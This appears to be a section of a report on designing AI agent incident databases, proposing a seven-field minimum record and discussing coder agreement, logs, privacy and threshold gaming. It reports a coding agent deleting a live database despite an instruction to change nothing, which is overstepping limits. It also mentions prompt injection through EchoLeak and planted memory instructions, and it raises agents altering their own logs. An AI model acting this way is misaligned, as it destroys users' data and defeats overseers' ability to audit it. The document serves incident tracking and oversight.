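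If databases record each system's properties instead of whether it is an agent, nobody has to agree on a definition first. An insurer could count every system that can move money, while a labor economist could use the same records to count only those that work for hours unattended. The records also remain usable when a definition changes. If the Census Bureau had asked separately about AI in production and AI in other business functions, it could probably have calculated its figure under both wordings instead of starting a new series.

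Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had no such fields to use when they looked for incidents involving agents among 3,754 records in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). They searched using a list of 98 agent products, the databases' own tags, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They checked 950 candidates against the original sources and kept 695. They also sampled 280 of the records that the search had not picked up and found that 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, or a quarter of the total.

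Wang and colleagues define an agent broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots, but they also recorded how much autonomy the system had in each incident. A reader who wants only the more autonomous systems can remove the 453 low-autonomy incidents and keep the other 242 without repeating the search.

A filter can only remove records, so the rule for entering the database has to be broad, like the 30-second engagement window for car crashes.

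The two approaches can work together. Lawmakers could base the duty to report on recorded properties, for example by requiring a report when a system changed data outside itself, nobody had approved that step, and the damage exceeded a set amount. Companies would have a clear rule, and readers could select the legally reportable incidents from a larger set.

### What existing proposals would record

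*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls for enough information to explain why an agent failed. It divides the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include the training data, the agent's standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the term doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

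They illustrate cognitive errors with a coding agent that has to add payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation) or fail to consider that subscribers pay every month (understanding). It might build its own form for card numbers instead of a safer ready-made one (decision), or leave out error handling (action).

To test such explanations, investigators need logs of the agent's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system, and details of its tools. Ezell and colleagues would put only the less sensitive information in the incident report, such as the exact model version and the actions that each tool allows. Developers would keep the rest, including complete logs, in case an investigator asked for it. EchoLeak shows the need for these records, because public accounts don't reveal whether Copilot failed to distinguish the attacker's hidden commands from the user's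 request, or identified them as malicious and carried them out anyway.

An investigator can use all of this, but statistics need a few fields that nearly everyone fills in. The reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues comes closer to this by requiring the model's name and version, the kind of harm, who suffered it and the suspected causes. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and can send a first report quickly and add to it later.

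But the template handles agents poorly. It has one optional text box for both autonomy and tools, and its list of intended uses includes facial recognition and hiring but not agents. A company whose coding agent deleted a database would probably have to choose "content generation" or "other."

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what reports of attacks on agents should contain. A report would include both the autonomy and tools that the agent's design allowed and those it used in the incident. These can differ widely, just as Android apps often request more permissions than they use. Both matter for counting, because the available tools help show whether a system was an agent, and the tools it used help show whether it acted. The report would also record whose identity the agent was using and which person or agent had delegated the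 task.

Incident reports describe only systems that were involved in an incident. The "agent capability sheets" that CSIS wants vendors to give defense buyers would describe the others too. CSIS would classify each system by six questions:

- where it sits in the buyer's workflow;
- what it can start by itself and what needs approval;
- whether it works with people or with other agents;
- who is responsible for its actions;
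- how earlier design choices shape its output;
- which human routines it disrupts.

CSIS wants the sheets for procurement and testing, but they could also supply the denominators for incident rates. Suppose an agency has sheets for 400 systems, 100 of which can change records without approval, and those 100 have 8 incidents in a year. The agency can then calculate a rate of 8 incidents per 100 systems of that kind a year, without matching an incident database to another organization's product list.

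A database should record facts about an agent rather than its autonomy level, because an entry that read only "level 3" would be useless without the name of the scale. Lassiter and Bent's compendium of ways to measure agents includes four autonomy scales. "Consultant" describes the AI at level 2 of one scale and the user at level 3 of another. One scale uses the word "agent" only for level 5, full autonomy, so most systems now called agents would not qualify.

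The OECD's scale, one of the four, would be easy to turn into a question because it describes what happens before an action: a person decides whether to act on the system's recommendation, the system acts only after approval, the system acts unless a person stops it, or the system acts with nobody involved.

The compendium also includes intervention rates, which measure how often people have to step in. Suppose an agent performs 100 tasks of 10 steps each, and a supervisor corrects it twice in each of 20 tasks. The intervention rate is 20 percent per task (20 of 100) but 4 percent per step (40 of 1,000).

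A risk score in the compendium multiplies the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations. If an agent breaks a rule in 50 of 1,000 test tasks, 40 with low severity (0.25) and 10 with high severity (1), the average severity is 0.4 and the risk is 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02. An incident database can't produce this score because it has no record of the 950 tasks without a violation.

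### A minimum record

Seven fields, most of them from these proposals, would be enough to apply many of the definitions now in use. They would supplement the date, product and sources that databases already hold. Whoever fills in a field would also mark it as known, estimated or unknown, as in Sidhu and colleagues' template. The table labels three fields as inferences because none of the proposals includes them in this form and they are inferred from the mismatches in published statistics.

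| Field | What to enter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | The tools the agent had, the tools it used, and whether it could change things or only read them | Pustozerova and colleagues; Ezell and colleagues |
| Approval in force at the time | Which of the OECD's four grades applied to the harmful step, and how many actions the agent had taken since the last human input | Lassiter and Bent for the grades; Wang and colleagues for the number of actions |
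| Causal role | Whether the agent acted, was the target, or produced output on which a person acted | *The Agent Incident Registry* |
| Realized or potential harm | Whether a real party suffered a consequence, and of what kind | *The Agent Incident Registry*; Sidhu and colleagues for the kinds |
| Setting | Public use, internal use or test | Inference |
| Unit of exposure | The total to divide by, such as sessions or tool calls, for the same kind of agent, setting and period | Inference, using the rates per task and per step in Lassiter and Bent |
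| Version of the definition | The name and date of the rules that the publisher used to admit and label the event | Inference |

The approval field should describe the step that caused the damage, because a product's default may differ from what the user chose that day. The setting field would keep a laboratory's test failures out of the incident rate for customers. California's reports will provide part of the setting information, since they must state whether an incident involved internal use.

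A person who reports an incident will seldom know the total for the exposure field, but naming the unit still helps researchers know which total to look for. The version field would let readers see where a series breaks instead of guessing from a sudden jump.

### The Replit deletion as a record

The table fills in the seven fields for the coding agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025.

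| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Could run commands that deleted a live database | Known, but the full list of tools is unknown |
| Approval in force at the time | No approval for each command, and an instruction to change nothing | Known, but the number of actions since the last human input is unknown |
| Causal role | The agent acted | Known |
| Realized or potential harm | Realized: a company lost its data, at least for a time | Known, but accounts differ on whether the loss was permanent |
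| Setting | Public use, by a customer | Known |
| Unit of exposure | Sessions in July 2025 in which Replit's agent could change a live database | Total unknown |
| Version of the definition | The Agent Incident Registry's rules as of September 5, 2026 | Known |

A reader can now use the AI Agent Index's tests of agency to decide whether to count the event. Staufer and colleagues require write access, a choice of tools and at least three tool calls without help. The deletion proves that the agent had write access. *The Agent Incident Registry* describes several consequential commands that nobody approved individually, so the agent very likely passes the three-call test too. The event stays in the count, though the Index also requires generality and the record has no field for it.

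A definition that admits only fully autonomous agents removes the event, because the registry labels the agent semi-autonomous.

The same filters work on the whole registry. It has 81 records in which a generative system acted and harm occurred. Keeping only semi-autonomous and fully autonomous agents leaves 72, and keeping only fully autonomous agents leaves 32. Anyone with the records can calculate all three totals.

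### Whether coders would agree

Even the Replit record could be placed at either of two levels on the OECD's scale, one where the agent acts unless a person stops it and one where it acts with nobody involved. The choice depends on whether the company's founder had a real chance to step in. Wang and colleagues note that the founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

Wang and colleagues used only two levels of autonomy because incident reports seldom contain enough detail for more. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and scored 0.95 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. That implies about three disagreements, though these coders had also helped write the rules. When sources lack detail, a database could likewise record only whether a person had approved the harmful step.

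Potential harm is likely to be the least reliable part of an incident record, because coders agree less about what might have happened than about what did. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a minor or plausibly could have. On similar scales, coders' agreement was 0.73 for the kind of harm, 0.67 for how the system failed and 0.58 for flags that marked a worst-case risk. Databases can make their records more reliable by recording whether harm occurred without grading how bad it could have been.

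How to record causal role is still unresolved. The disputed labels in the Agent Incident Registry can change its share of harmful incidents considerably, and nobody has tested whether independent coders would agree on them.

### Logs, privacy and the burden of reporting

Developers hold most of the evidence. A user can report that files disappeared but may not have the agent's logs, and those logs may be deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. An outsider may take longer than 30 days to notice an incident. The Philadelphia police learned of the false murder tip only after 81 days.

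The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. But Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules don't prescribe fields for tool calls or delegation, and that six months may be too short to discover an attack prepared gradually.

A company could fill in the short record as soon as anyone notices an incident, before the logs expire. Ezell and colleagues also suggest storing logs longer when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions. Without a law, though, all of this depends on developers' cooperation. There is also no good way yet to handle an agent that alters its own logs, or an attacker who knows the reporting rules and designs an attack that won't show up in a report.

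Logs would not replace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite research by Yan and colleagues on incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3 percent of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest.

Complete logs can contain customers' messages, passwords and trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardized reports use broad categories instead of narrative text, so that each category includes enough incidents to hide any single company. But even a short record can identify a company. Five kinds of tools, four grades of approval, three causal roles, two harm outcomes and three settings make 360 combinations, so the Agent Incident Registry's 487 records would average fewer than two per combination.

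Publishers could release totals for only two or three fields at a time, but then outsiders couldn't apply every filter themselves. Someone with access to the full records would have to do it for them. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker might cause an incident to force a company to disclose secrets, so what a company stores and what it publishes need separate rules.

Sidhu and colleagues recognize that a wider duty to report could burden both companies and the authorities that review reports by hand. They propose asking first for what a reporter can reasonably provide and leaving detailed causes for later. Software could fill in the tools and approvals from the logs, and a person could judge the causal role and the harm.

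Near misses are harder to record individually because permission checks may block thousands of actions a day. Companies could report totals instead, but totals can't be filtered later by a new definition of "agent".

Fear of blame may discourage incident reports more than the effort of filing them does. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, avoid punishing reporters, and remove identifying details. This is the best available solution, although a software company may worry more about lawsuits and lost customers than about regulators.

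### Thresholds and definitions that age

Companies may design agents to fall just below a legal threshold, such as a minimum number of tool calls. Databases could expose this by recording the actual number, which would show products clustering just below the threshold. Regulators could then change the threshold and recount the old records. Recording each product's tools also helps against misleading labels, since an "assistant" that can delete files would still be listed as having write access.

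Approval given without review is harder to detect. A company could add a confirmation button that users press without reading, and every action would look supervised. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a case in which an agent writes code that exposes private data and a person presses "approve." Recording the number of actions since the last human input would reveal the worst abuses, such as one click for 200 commands, but no field in a short record can show whether the person understood what they approved.

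Outdated definitions do less harm if databases keep the facts used to classify each incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* sorts the triggers of incidents into eight families but keeps the original wording, so a later curator can sort them again. Categories may also stay useful for longer if they describe what happened between an agent and its user instead of the agent's technology. Wang and colleagues identified 12 kinds of failure, such as a user having no time to stop an action, and found all 12 at both low and high autonomy.

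Analysts can't apply a new definition to old records if it depends on information that wasn't recorded. For example, a form from 2023 might not have had a field for whether an agent could write to its own memory. Pustozerova and colleagues now want reports to include this because attackers can plant instructions in that memory. Developers who still have the logs could add the missing field to old records. If they have deleted the logs, there will be a break in the series, and the version field can only show readers where it occurs.
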